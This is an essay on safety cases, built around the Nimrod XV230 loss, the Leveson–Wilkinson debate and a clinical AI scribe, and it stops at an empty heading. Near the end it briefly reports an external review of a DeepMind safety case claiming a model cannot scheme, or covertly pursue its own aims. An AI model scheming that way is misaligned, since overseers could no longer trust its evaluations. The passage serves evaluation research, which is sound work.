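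Language models may reduce the work of pooling by doing some of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for STPA, then applies STPA to this kind of tool. It identifies several hazards, including that a report could be emailed with unresolved validation errors. An engineer who usually gets good hazard lists from such a tool might also stop checking them, much as doctors do with drafts. Pooling ten lists from one model may help less than pooling lists from ten people, since the model could miss the same hazards every time.

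### From the analysis to the safety case

An author can turn each step of an STPA into claims. Mylius describes a pattern for doing this, which for the pump could produce the following chain:

- The top goal is "The pump is acceptably safe for use in this intensive care unit".
- Below it is a goal about a loss: "Patients do not come to harm from a wrong dose of insulin".
- The next goal is about a hazard: "The patient's blood sugar stays within the safe range".
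- Below that is a goal about an unsafe control action: "The nurse takes over in time when the pump cannot control blood sugar".
- The lowest goal is about a causal scenario: "The nurse can tell when the pump's target is wrong for the patient".
- The solution is a report of simulations in which nurses had to notice a wrong target.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers a similar pattern in GSN that also works for fault trees and FMEA. For each countermeasure, the safety case needs evidence that the team identified the right requirement, built it into the design and verified the result. The researchers tried an early version with a class of master's students, and four of the six groups could use it directly.

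Such a chain makes the safety case easier to update. If the hospital changes the pump's display, the author can follow the links from the display to the claim about what nurses notice, and see that the old simulations may no longer support that claim.

A hazard analysis is weak evidence that "All credible hazards have been identified", which SCSC's example treats as an assumption. An STPA report shows what the team looked for and what they found. The safety case's author could support a more modest claim about how well the team searched by recording who took part, which shifts they observed and how far separate analysts agreed.

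The overlap between two analysts' lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a wood by comparing two separate catches, and software engineers have used the same calculation for defects. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the analysts found 25, so they missed about five. If only 5 hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the analysts would have missed about half of them.

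This calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are harder to find than others, and those that neither analyst could have imagined don't affect the numbers, so the estimate will usually be too low. It can show that a search was poor, but not that it was complete. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee that the analyst will find every hazard.

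STPA, FRAM and SEIPS also don't estimate how large an effect is. STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe action without asking how likely it is, even if a safeguard already exists, which stops them from dismissing a hazard too early. But the group of practices with a limit of 100 errors a week needs to know whether its doctors will miss 20% of faulty drafts or 50%, and an STPA would produce the same entry in either case: "The doctor signs a note that contains a significant error".

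The group can at least use the entry to decide what to measure once the scribe is in use. For the pump, a hospital could record how long nurses take to respond to each request for help and check whether that time grows as they get used to the machine.

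## What the Nimrod Review found about a safety case that became paperwork

A hazard analysis works only if the people doing it want to find hazards. The people who write a safety case may not want to, because they usually work for an organisation that has already decided to use the system. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors produced a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after they finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

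The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, and that the one it had was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### A fire that may have needed no fault

XV230 had refuelled in the air before the fire. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* sets out the likely sequence. Fuel overflowed through a valve, ran along the outside of the aircraft towards the tail and seeped back in through joints. It reached a dry bay, a compartment that also contained a duct full of very hot air, and the duct's insulation had gaps. The bay had no fire detector or extinguisher, and the crew could not get to it.

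Engineers had created this layout in stages, according to the Review's executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the source of the fuel remains uncertain. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a leaking fuel coupling was as likely as an overflow. Haddon-Cave had newer evidence and considered the overflow more likely.

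In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave called the loss "a pure technical failure". The Military Aviation Authority disagrees, because it is at least as likely as not that nothing failed and that the valve and the duct were both working as designed. If so, the RAF lost XV230 in much the same way as NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, through an interaction between parts that each met their requirements.

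### How three organisations signed it off

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's speech describes the work as "entirely outsourced", but this understates the responsibility of the Ministry's team.

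BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified" (some were both). The Review's executive summary says that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully either. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised, in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

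One of the unfinished entries, Hazard H73, concerned a catastrophic fire involving the hot duct. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified, and the Ministry's team then classified it as "tolerable". The hazard log therefore described much of the danger that destroyed XV230 while there was still time to deal with it, but nobody followed it up.

The safety case entirely omitted one part of the danger, the overflow valve's position just ahead of the dry bay. Crews had already seen fuel come out of this valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further aft. Other statements in the safety case were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists several, which people familiar with the aircraft could probably have corrected.

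| Claim in the safety case | Fact | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system | Anyone who looked inside |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it in flight, for air conditioning | Any Nimrod crew |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some of the insulation was missing or in poor condition | Maintenance staff |
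| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and still leaked regularly in 2006 | Anyone with the leak records |

The last of these errors is large. At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet would need about 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop to produce 30 leaks a year. The comparison is rough, because the estimate may have been for a single coupling and each aircraft had many. Even so, the safety case called such leaks "improbable" when the RAF's own records showed they were routine.

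### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these errors to an assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this would see the safety case as a record of what they already knew, and would see a missing classification or an unread report as untidy paperwork rather than a danger to the crew.

The Nimrod's long record of safe flying was evidence of safety, but it was weaker evidence than it sounded. The RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods in other accidents, including one that ditched after a fire the crew could not put out. The fleet had also changed over its 30 years of flying. The refuelling equipment was about half that age, the seals and insulation were getting older, and the RAF was using the aircraft more heavily because of the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. In November 2004, while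 the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Even a perfect record proves less than people tend to think. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with this (at 95% confidence) is about 3/*n*. Suppose the group of GP practices in the earlier example has produced 30,000 scribe notes, or three weeks' work, and knows of no injured patient. The true rate could still be as high as one injury in 10,000 notes, which for this group would be one a week. The calculation also assumes that the group would hear about every injury and that doctors will keep checking the notes as they did in those three weeks.

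The people responsible for the Nimrod safety case were also short of time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while repeatedly reorganising itself. The head of the Nimrod team also had to support two wars and keep old aircraft flying because their replacements were late. Haddon-Cave says this pressure partly explains the team's failures but doesn't excuse them. Managers can evidently skim a safety case under the same workflow pressure that leads doctors to skim a note.

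In July 1998, an RAF team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned of too few staff, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. The notes of a meeting two months later dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

### The twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general:

1. **Length.** The documents are long and repetitive, often because a thick report helps to justify the invoice.
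2. **Obscure language.** Readers struggle to understand them.
3. **Wood for the trees.** Authors give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
4. **Archaeology.** For old equipment, authors dig out design paperwork from decades earlier.
5. **Routine outsourcing.** Consultants who may never have seen the equipment write the safety case.
6. **No operator input.** The people who use and maintain the equipment contribute little or nothing.
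7. **Disproportionate cost.** The price bears no relation to the risks.
8. **Ignoring age.** Authors describe the equipment as designed, without the effects of wear.
9. **Compliance only.** Authors write to satisfy a rule, and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
10. **Audits of process.** Auditors check that people followed the procedure, not whether the content is right.
11. **Self-fulfilling argument.** Authors argue that the system is safe and don't ask why it might not be.
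12. **Documents that nobody keeps alive.** The safety case sits on a shelf once it is finished.

Some of these mainly waste money. Those about operators, age, self-fulfilling arguments, audits and neglected documents are more serious for hazards that arise from use, because each can keep a change in people's behaviour out of the safety case.

Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the safety case existed. This is probably why it was wrong about when the hot duct was used, which any crew could have explained. An AI scribe supplier who has never watched a busy surgery could just as easily write in its safety case that doctors read every note.

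Haddon-Cave's complaint about safety cases that describe equipment "as designed" concerns corrosion and worn parts, but working habits also change over time. A safety case based on how doctors are supposed to use an AI scribe leaves out how their use changes after six months' practice, just as the Nimrod's safety case omitted the state of its insulation.

Haddon-Cave warns in his speech that GSN can encourage self-fulfilling arguments, because the author starts with the goal "the system is safe" and works down until every branch has support. A defeater such as "doctors will check less once most drafts are right" helps to counter this, but only if the author is willing to write it. An auditor could catch an author who leaves it out, but an auditor who checks only process will see a hazard log, a training record and a signature on every note, and will pass the practice.

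Finally, the full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. A practice manager about to add five appointments to each clinic won't consult a safety case this hard to reach.

### Lord Cullen had found much the same on the railways

An inquiry into one lost aircraft is weak evidence of how common these problems are, but Haddon-Cave could point to an earlier inquiry in another industry. Lord Cullen, whose report on Piper Alpha had brought safety cases to the North Sea, later investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. By then the railways also had safety cases, and Cullen reported that these tended to become bureaucratic.

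Cullen also heard that operators relied too heavily on consultants. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using them to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and that the work had to be done in-house and involve everyone. Some executives said they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Another witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

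The two inquiries were not wholly independent, since Lord Cullen helped Haddon-Cave's team. But the witnesses at Ladbroke Grove were talking about trains, several years before XV230 caught fire, so the Nimrod's problems were probably not unique to one aircraft or contractor.

### From safety case to "Risk Case"

Haddon-Cave still wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable". The Review recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It also recommended renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety, and shortening its definition to "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

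Risk Cases would follow six principles, abbreviated as SHAPED: Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite. These are sensible, but "document-lite" needs care when a case relies on how people behave. To show that doctors correct most of a scribe's errors, the group of practices may need to audit thousands of notes. The argument can still be short, as long as brevity isn't used as a reason to skip the audit.

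The new name may matter less than it seems, because an author who already believes that the aircraft is safe can write "the risks are controlled" as easily as "the system is safe". But Haddon-Cave also endorsed advice from two safety engineers at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should indicate where more work is needed. This is a stronger safeguard, because it is harder to present 40% of the hazards as a detail in a document that has a section for unfinished work.

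### What the Ministry accepted

The government accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave told an oil industry conference in 2013 (Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*). In December 2009 the Ministry of Defence announced the two main reforms, which were to create the Military Aviation Authority, with an independent body to audit air safety, and to revise who was responsible for the safe operation of aircraft. The Authority opened on 1 April 2010. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* judged many of the reforms complete but noted that the Authority had never been fully staffed.

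The Ministry of Defence did not adopt the Risk Case, which Feakins and colleagues say it reviewed and rejected. Its current policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), keeps the term "safety case" and almost the same definition. But the Ministry now reserves safety cases for systems too complex for an ordinary risk assessment, and asks that their scope be proportionate (the P in SHAPED) to the risk. The policy also counts organisational arrangements and interactions between people and equipment as possible parts of a system, so someone writing a safety case could easily justify including workflow pressure.

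The Ministry also departed from Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the regulator own each aircraft's Risk Case. Under the present rules, a senior commander responsible for operating the aircraft usually owns the safety case once the aircraft is in service, and the regulator stays separate. This is arguably an improvement, because a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own work.

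The reforms did not stop safety cases from becoming paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority says that safety cases have all too often been stores of evidence with no argument, and that its audits found people did not properly understand how to develop or use one. This is some evidence that new owners and a new regulator are not enough to change how people write safety cases. The nuclear regulator, ONR, evidently thinks the lesson applies to its industry too, since its guide for inspectors has an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings, together with seven "traps" that Kelly described in 2008.

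### The dispute over dates and blame

Haddon-Cave dated the decline of the Ministry's airworthiness system from the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, which led to years of cuts and reorganisation. The Nimrod Review singled out ten people for significant criticism, of whom three worked for BAE Systems, two for QinetiQ and five for the Ministry or the armed forces.

*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a website critical of the Review, rejects this account and argues that systemic failures went back to the mid-1980s, that Haddon-Cave disregarded the evidence for this, and that officers who served after 1998 took the blame without a right of reply. A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, quotes the Review's terms of reference, which covered the period from 1979.

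The critic has a point about the dates. The RAF team that warned of overstretch in July 1998 said its findings matched those of surveys from the previous two years. So at least some of the strain on the Nimrod force must have begun before the defence review could have caused it. But Haddon-Cave blamed design decisions from 1969, 1979 and 1989 in his Review, so he did not treat everything before 1998 as sound. He also interviewed the head of the Nimrod team, although an interview is not the same as a chance to answer the finished criticisms.

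The dispute affects how much the cuts explain and whether the Review blamed the right people, but it gives little reason to think better of the safety case. BAE Systems admitted failings in its work, and Army Technology reported that the head of the Nimrod team told the inquest about mistakes in the hazard assessment. The dry bay had no fire suppression system, regardless of who was responsible for the claim that it did.

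### How much of this applies to AI

The danger on the Nimrod was a design flaw. The duct, the valve and the gap in fire protection had been in the aircraft for more than a decade when the safety case was written, so its writers could have found them. A safety case written before launch can't examine a doctor's habits in the sixth month with an AI scribe, because they haven't formed yet. The loss of XV230 is therefore poor evidence that safety cases can't capture hazards of use. Haddon-Cave concluded nearly the opposite about the Nimrod, that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, given that Hazard H73 was already in the log, but it assumes that the Ministry would have paid for a remedy during its cuts.

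The Nimrod is also a single case, which investigators examined because the aircraft had exploded. Leveson has since used it in a paper on the limits of safety cases. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* finds that paper somewhat unbalanced because it gives the Nimrod so much space.

The mistake about the duct comes closest to a hazard of use because it was about what crews did. The crews had not adapted or cut a corner, since the air conditioning was meant to run in flight. The work-as-imagined in the safety case was wrong about something they did routinely and openly. People who write a safety case from documents in this way are even less likely to learn that doctors skim, since doctors have some reason to keep quiet about it.

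But people who write safety cases for AI can stop looking for hazards in the same way. Imagine that the group of practices has used its scribe for a year when someone asks for an updated safety case. The doctors like the scribe and no patient has complained. The manager who gets the job has a week to do it, and copies the supplier's hazard log. The group's safety officer signs the result. Everyone involved is honest, but nobody has looked at how the doctors work. Feakins and colleagues see a similar danger for frontier AI, and warn that safety cases could fall into the trap of "paper safety".

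The assumption that a system is safe anyway could last even longer in a clinic than it did in the RAF. Maintenance staff recorded the Nimrod's fuel leaks, and NASA recorded foam damage to the Space Shuttle, but a clinic has no record of unread notes unless it decides to keep one.

Haddon-Cave's main remedy, involving front-line staff, may also work less well for a scribe. The Review quotes an RAF commander who wanted air and ground crews to help with any new Nimrod safety case, because they knew most about the aircraft and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. A fire on board can kill the aircrew, but when a scribe leaves out an allergy, the patient suffers the reaction and the doctor still saves two minutes. Front-line staff can also get used to a danger, as people around the Nimrod did with its fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Doctors should help to write the safety case for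 their scribe, but so should some of their patients, who have more to lose from a wrong note.

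## Whether the fault lies in safety cases or in how they are written

Haddon-Cave and Leveson disagree about why safety cases go wrong, though Hawkins notes that they describe much the same problems. Haddon-Cave thought the Ministry of Defence had used a good method badly on the Nimrod. Leveson, who created STPA, thinks the method itself misleads people, and argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins calls her probably the most prominent critic of safety cases.

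The cause of flaws in safety cases matters to a medical practice that uses an AI scribe. If people who write safety cases mainly need more time, better training and a tougher reviewer, the practice could write a good safety case about how its doctors check notes. But if arguing for safety distorts anyone's judgement, better writers may only make the mistakes more persuasive.

### Leveson's argument

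Leveson uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument that a system is safe. The reasoning appears in a set of slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, and in Leveson's 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. It has five steps:

1. The author of a safety case sets out to argue that a system is safe.
2. People who set out to prove something notice the evidence for it and interpret unclear evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias.
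3. It is always possible to argue that a system is safe, and to find some evidence for this, whether or not it is true.
4. Reviewers have the same bias as authors, and no reviewer can be an expert in every kind of argument that a company might submit.
5. Regulators should therefore not certify systems on the basis of such arguments. They would do better to require specific precautions based on past experience.

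Leveson's description of what authors set out to do fits most safety cases, and Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). But the Ministry of Defence's standard also tells contractors to look for counter-evidence, which Leveson's description leaves out.

Confirmation bias could affect how an author interprets evidence about a scribe. In the Californian pilot described earlier, doctors left about 15% of drafts unedited. An author who wants the safety case to succeed will probably take this as a sign that the drafts were good, while a sceptic will suspect that the doctors didn't read them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

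However, a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on the same mailing list, points out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for them have many flaws. Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect. That is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show how often regulators accepted an incorrect one for a dangerous system.

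The claim that someone can always argue for safety also applies to Leveson's alternative. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime at HSE, replied that a set of rules also contains an argument: "follow these rules and you will be safe". Nobody has to write that argument down or defend it. For example, a rule that clinicians must review every AI draft depends on their having time to do so, but a practice could comply on paper without anyone checking that they do.

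### Who checks the argument?

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so much on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to this.

Leveson argues that few countries have enough inspectors to review safety cases properly. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had around 100 specialists for 105 installations. In the United States, about 60 inspectors covered 3,500 installations, or about 58 each. Leveson expected safety cases there to "devolve into lack of any adequate regulatory oversight". Prescriptive rules need fewer staff because checking that a rig has a required valve takes less work than assessing an argument that the rig is safe without it.

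Even a well-staffed regulator may not understand what it reviews. Leveson describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to follow in detail. When she asked how they could then know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. This is only an anecdote, but someone reviewing a scribe could easily be in the same position if the supplier submits a simulation of how doctors' attention changes over two years.

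By contrast, a message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports no systematic bias among assessors its writer knows who work mostly with safety cases. It also describes companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case regimes. If this is common, the two kinds of regulation differ less in practice than the debate suggests.

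The reply from offshore regulation therefore depends on the quality of the reviewer. The standards require a named clinical safety officer for an AI scribe, but that person works for the supplier or practice that wants to go ahead. Wilkinson's defence of North Sea safety cases does not cover this arrangement.

### Why accident rates do not settle it

Leveson writes in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates", and gives offshore oil as the example. Wilkinson replies that the paper cites no source for this claim and that published data, for instance from the North Sea, do not support the claim. But the series he points to starts in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so it can't show what happened when the regime was introduced.

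Leveson has since given a good reason not to rely on such comparisons. In the mailing list discussion, she calls it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety, and points out that Britain had a good workplace safety record long before safety cases. The same caution applies to her own favourable examples, civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson notes that one organisation runs the American submarines and that they come in only a few classes, whereas offshore installations vary widely and belong to many companies. Detailed rules are therefore easier to write for the submarines.

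Major accidents are also too rare for a fair test. Suppose two industries are identical except that one uses safety cases, which halve its rate of major accidents. If the industry without them expects λ accidents, the expected difference is λ/2, with a standard deviation of about √(1.5λ). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, so λ has to be about 47. Researchers would have to wait for roughly 47 major accidents in one industry and 24 in the other, and neither industry could change in any other way in the meantime.

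### Kelly's seven traps

The seven traps in the nuclear regulator's guide come from a 2008 article in which Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN at York, asked whether safety cases were working. Each trap has an obvious equivalent for a scribe.

| Trap | What it could look like for a scribe |
|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case explains away a known problem because a redesign would cost too much | "The scribe sometimes drops the word 'no', but doctors will notice" |
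| The document-centric view treats the document as the aim | The practice buys a report from a consultant and changes nothing |
| The approximation to the truth leaves out awkward details | "All hazards are mitigated", with a reference to a log that has open entries |
| The prescriptive safety case is routine and full of detail, but has no convincing argument | The practice puts its name on the supplier's template |
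| Shelf-ware is a safety case that nobody opens again | A manager adds appointments without consulting it |
| An imbalance of skills means that people can write a safety case but not challenge one | The reviewer has never studied how people use software |
| The illusion of pictures is false confidence from an impressive diagram | A neat GSN tree rests on the words "clinician reviews note" |

The traps on Kelly's list are faults of practice, since an author could avoid all of them and still write a safety case. But two of them, apologetic safety cases and approximations to the truth, are what we would expect if Leveson is right, because an author who has to conclude that a system is safe has a reason to explain away whatever does not fit. Kelly and Leveson could agree on what is wrong with a particular safety case and still disagree about whether a better author would have avoided the problem.

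### Activity that cannot reveal danger

In 2017, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described "probative blindness", in which an organisation does safety work that raises everyone's confidence but could not have revealed a danger even if there was one. This can happen even when whoever writes the safety case is unbiased. Feakins and colleagues cite the article in their work on frontier AI.

Safety work is informative only if its result would probably be different for a safe system and an unsafe one. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that doctors correct at least 80% of the significant errors in a scribe's drafts. The signature log shows that doctors signed every note. But doctors have to sign a note to close it, so the log would look the same whether or not they had read the notes. The manager should still think the chance is 50%, but will probably feel reassured.

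The manager could instead give the doctors simulated drafts with planted errors. Suppose a group that meets the 80% target would pass this test nine times in ten, and a group that doesn't would pass two times in ten. By Bayes' rule, a pass would multiply the odds that the doctors meet the target by the ratio of these two figures, 4.5, which would raise the manager's confidence from 50% to 82%. A fail would lower it to 11%.

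Unlike pipes, people can behave differently when they know they are being tested, which makes the test less informative. Doctors who know about the test will read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon. If this lets a careless group pass eight times in ten, a pass raises the manager's confidence only from 50% to 53%. The test still costs as much and looks just as rigorous in the safety case, but it is almost as uninformative as the signature log.

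Removing confirmation bias would not solve this, because a neutral author who has only signature logs still cannot tell whether people checked what they signed. A strict list of required documents would not help either if signature logs were on it.

### Why hazards of use are especially exposed

Good evidence about what people do takes a lot of work to gather. The audit described earlier needed about 5,000 notes, whereas a training record already exists, so an author with a week to finish the safety case will naturally cite the record.

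The people who affect the hazard are also often absent when the author writes about it. Few practices would think to invite patients, and some of the doctors who will use the scribe in its second year have not joined yet. The manager who sets appointment lengths may also be absent, and may well be the author's boss, which would make it awkward to write that the schedule leaves too little time to check notes. It is also awkward to write that the practice's doctors sign notes they haven't read, because that accuses colleagues of negligence.

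The statement "users will be trained" causes none of these difficulties. The author can arrange the training, it costs little and offends nobody, and an auditor can confirm that it took place. The statement may be true, but it doesn't describe how staff will behave several months later, which is what the hazard depends on.

Safety case authors sometimes propose weak measures because they have no power to take stronger ones. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied hospital teams that had found hazards arising from staffing levels and poorly connected computer systems. The teams had no authority to hire nurses or replace the computers, and less biased authors in the same jobs would have had no more, so the teams often fell back on weaker measures such as training and procedures.

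### What the research on effectiveness has found

Researchers know little about whether safety cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, describe the evidence as poor and say that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". All three work at York, where much of the method was developed, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They found plenty of research on how to draw, automate and formalise safety cases, but very little on whether companies would do better to spend the money on other safety work.

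They also point out that safety cases very likely have some effect. At the least, writing one takes money and staff time that the organisation could have used elsewhere, and it may leave the organisation's engineers overconfident.

Sujan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the car, aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries. They cite an evaluation of Britain's rules for major chemical sites, which require a document similar to a safety case. The evaluation found no direct evidence that accident risk had fallen. They also cite a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand, where the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach despite flaws in how companies used them. This acceptance is evidence of the industry's opinion, which could be wrong.

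Wilkinson puts more weight on a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, of the British regime's perceived benefits and drawbacks. The review found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies first thought about their operations in a structured way when they wrote a safety case. Views on whether safety culture had improved were more mixed. These findings suggest that the benefit may come from doing the analysis, which a company could do without arguing that its system is safe.

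Liberati and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from healthcare. They followed a programme in which teams at nine NHS hospital sites analysed risks in routine care, such as prescribing and handovers between shifts. The teams had to write safety cases for their own senior managers, with no regulator involved. The researchers carried out 143 interviews and read the 13 resulting safety cases, which ran from 14 to 360 pages including appendices.

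None of the 13 safety cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, or an explicit discussion of whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that they had controlled them, and some listed what the project had done instead of saying how safe the patients now were. One team reported 99 ways care could fail and concluded that the process needed a radical redesign. A participant recalled telling the hospital's board that "our processes are unsafe".

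This is evidence against a strong version of Leveson's argument. The programme asked these teams for a claim of safety, and several described danger instead. But they did not need anyone's approval to keep treating patients, and some hoped that a frightening document would persuade managers to give them money. This gave them an incentive to find problems, which is the opposite of a supplier's incentive. The study suggests that what authors want from their readers matters at least as much as the instruction to argue for safety, although it covered only nine sites in one programme and can't prove this.

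The programme did not measure whether safety cases made patients safer, but it showed that producing them takes scarce skills. Teams struggled to decide where a process such as prescribing began and ended, and they described the writing as difficult and slow despite training and expert support from the programme.

An ordinary NHS organisation is likely to have less help. A study of almost 15,000 deployments of digital technology in the NHS found that only about a quarter were fully assured. A 2026 safety investigation of electronic prescribing found that hospital trusts were short of skills and resources. Where nobody has completed the safety work, a failure is poor evidence against safety cases as a method. But if most organisations lack the skills and resources to do the work properly, that is a practical objection to requiring it, similar to Leveson's complaint about regulators.

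### Remedies, and what happened when people tried them

Several of the proposed remedies assign someone to attack the argument. A defeater, such as "doctors will check less once most drafts are right", challenges a single claim. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a demanding standard for when to stop looking for problems. The argument should be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered possible problems so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment.

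For a hazard that arises from use, this standard probably cannot be met before launch, since the first six months of real use will almost certainly produce new information. It still helps expose claims that are too strong. "Doctors will correct 80% of errors for two years" is not indefeasible. "The practice will measure the correction rate every month and stop using the scribe if it falls below 80%" comes closer, because the author has already stated what will happen if doctors correct too few errors. But someone could still question whether the practice would really stop.

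Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. Under it, authors should actively look for defeaters and judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. A signature log would fail this test. Reviewers can also build a counter-case, a separate argument that the safety case's conclusion is wrong or unsupported.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers built three counter-cases to a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. Any one of the counter-cases, if strong enough, would undermine that claim. The reviewers judged that only two of the company's five evaluations meaningfully supported the claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. They concluded that the safety case did not yet justify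 its conclusion in the strong form stated.

So reviewers can use counter-cases to find serious weaknesses in a published safety case, but the review doesn't show whether they find more than a competent reviewer would without them. It would also help to know what reviewers conclude when they attack a sound safety case. If they always conclude that the argument is unjustified, their verdict can't distinguish good safety cases from bad ones.

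More radically, Matthew Squair, an engineer on the mailing list, would have more faith in a safety case if its author argued that the system was unsafe. He compares safety to a scientific hypothesis, which people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it. Someone writing such a case would presumably have the opposite bias and exaggerate the dangers. In most settings that is the less harmful mistake, but a hospital that rejects a useful scribe because of far-fetched hazards also harms patients, because their doctors then have less time for them.

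Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" and Sujan and colleagues' proposal to use safety cases for setting out risks are milder versions of the same idea. Both could run into the problems seen in the hospital programme, where senior managers received honest accounts of hazards that they could not fix alone, such as staff shortages. Some managers worried about what the press would do with such a document, and others feared that describing one department's risk well would divert money from worse risks elsewhere. One compared the funding of safety measures to waiting for a death before paying for a zebra crossing.

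Sujan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they said that healthcare organisations need assurance from regulators that they will not suffer for disclosing risks. Without that assurance, a manager who reads an alarming safety case will probably make it known that the next one should be less alarming.

Independent review helps only if the reviewer checks the safety case properly, which the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do, and has the power to reject it. For an AI scribe, the reviewer would need to be free to spend a day watching a clinic, and the practice would have to agree beforehand not to launch the scribe over the reviewer's objection.

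Prescriptive rules could also help. Wilkinson points out that Lord Cullen recommended both prescriptive rules and safety cases for the North Sea, so the two can be combined. If a rule required practices to reserve two minutes for checking each note, a manager couldn't argue for dropping that time. The safety case would then have to explain why two minutes is enough. The rule would need revising as scribes change, which is the usual weakness of prescriptive rules in a fast-moving industry.

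### What would tell the two readings apart

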